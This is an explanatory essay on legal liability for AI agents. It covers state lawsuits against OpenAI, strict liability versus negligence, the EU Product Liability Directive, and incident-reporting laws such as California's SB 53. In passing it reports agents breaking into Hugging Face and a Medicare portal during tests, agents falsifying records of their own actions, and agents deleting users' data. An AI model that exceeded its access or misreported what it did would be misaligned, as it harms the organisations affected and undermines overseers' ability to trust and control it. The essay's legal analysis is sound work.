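In June 2026, Florida brought a broader set of claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that the state's consumer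 law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and that a violation is wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under that law, a wilful violation may therefore involve only negligence.

On October 14, eight more states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims echo earlier ones against Meta. Boone reports that these suits concern harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT, so they are little guide to how courts will treat agents.

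A coalition of attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face breach by asking OpenAI to stop the tests behind it until the company could show they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI's data security and false statements by ChatGPT, and in 2025 it opened another into companion chatbots from seven companies. Both inquiries began before the agent incidents of 2026.

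Four nonprofits filed a wider case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Unlike Bonta, private claimants under this law must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and resources to respond to a threat, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it that way.

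### Liability without fault

American courts have long applied strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A claimant could argue that testing agents that can break into computers is also abnormally dangerous, but developers would reply that good containment makes the tests reasonably safe.

Courts also apply strict liability to defective products, though they disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. If a court accepts that an agent is a product, the claimant still has to prove a defect. For a design defect, that often means arguing about whether a safer design was feasible, much as in a negligence case.

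The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and earlier products remain under the old rules.

Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its photographs, and the agent deletes them all. The parents still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, which would be difficult without the developer's records. Two sets of rules help them:

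- **Disclosure.** Once the parents have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents may need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

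A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence resembles an argument about foreseeability, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what a reasonable company would have known.

The directive would not help most victims of the 2025 and 2026 agent incidents. Only natural persons can claim, so a European company in PocketOS's position could not recover the value of its booking records. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a dentist who owned a practice personally could not recover the value of the practice's booking records either. A company that merely deploys somebody else's agent is also not usually liable as a manufacturer.

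In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these claims. Fault would still have been required, but if a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses must still rely on national negligence and contract law, which varies across the EU's 27 members.

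### Whether strict liability should replace negligence

One of the main arguments for strict liability, which the economist Steven Shavell made in 1980, is that negligence law gives companies a reason to take care but little reason to consider whether an activity is worth its remaining risk. At the dental-software company, a narrow credential and separate backups left a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 loss, or an expected $1,000 a year. Suppose the clinics would bear all the loss, and the agent saves the company $800 a year over a simple matching program. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, so it keeps the agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $1,000 a year and would switch to the program. A court could in theory find the choice of an agent negligent, but courts rarely examine whether an activity was worth doing.

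Under strict liability, victims also don't have to reconstruct the decisions of a company that holds nearly all the evidence. It reduces hindsight bias too, because nobody has to guess how likely the harm looked beforehand.

There are good arguments against it. Victims can often prevent harm more cheaply than developers, as PocketOS could have done by keeping a recent backup elsewhere. If a developer had to pay for every deletion, its careful customers would subsidise its careless ones through higher prices, unless courts reduced awards for the customer's own fault. Small developers might be unable to buy insurance. Any liability rule has less effect on a company that cannot pay, and the nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

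These arguments support different rules for different victims. A deployer chooses its agent, sets its permissions and signs a contract, so negligence and contract law suit its claims fairly well. Hugging Face had no such choice about OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI controlled both the agents and the evidence. Strict liability looks fairer for outsiders in that position. Assessing fault would still be necessary to award punitive damages, divide liability among defendants and decide what to repair.

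### What developers have to report

Several new laws require companies that develop the most powerful models to report serious incidents, even if nobody sues. A small deployer such as PocketOS would not have to report anything under these laws.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
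| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

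A voluntary EU code of practice adds reporting deadlines to Article 55, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, so an investigation into a late report would have to establish what the provider knew and when.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of both thresholds.

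SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions during a hacking test. The state could argue that a hacking test is not designed to provoke deception, but it would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. It is therefore doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, and even more doubtful that it required OpenAI to report the warnings of May and June.

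Ordinary data-breach laws do not fill this gap well. They generally require the organisation that held the personal data to notify people, so after an agent breaks in, the main duty falls on the victim organisation.

### Models used only inside a company

The models in the Hugging Face attack included a research model that OpenAI had not released. Rules that apply only once a company sells or releases a product may never cover such a model, even if its agents can access the internet.

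The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines extend a provider's duties back to the start of training for a model that it later releases. Whether Article 55 covers an incident could therefore depend on a commercial decision, made months later, to release the model or abandon it. The Product Liability Directive can cover a product that a company first uses commercially in the EU without selling it, but it similarly excludes a test that stays in an American laboratory.

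California deals with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report incidents whether or not the model has been released. But the threshold for harm is high, so agents could enter dozens of organisations' systems without the developer having to report it, and outsiders may have no other way to find out. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI emailed it.

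Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not the developer has released the model. That would cover both the Medicare portal and Hugging Face incidents. It would also produce many reports of trivial events, such as an agent opening a page behind a paywall. For those, a short notice to the affected organisation might be enough, with a full report to the regulator when an agent obtains private data or administrator rights.
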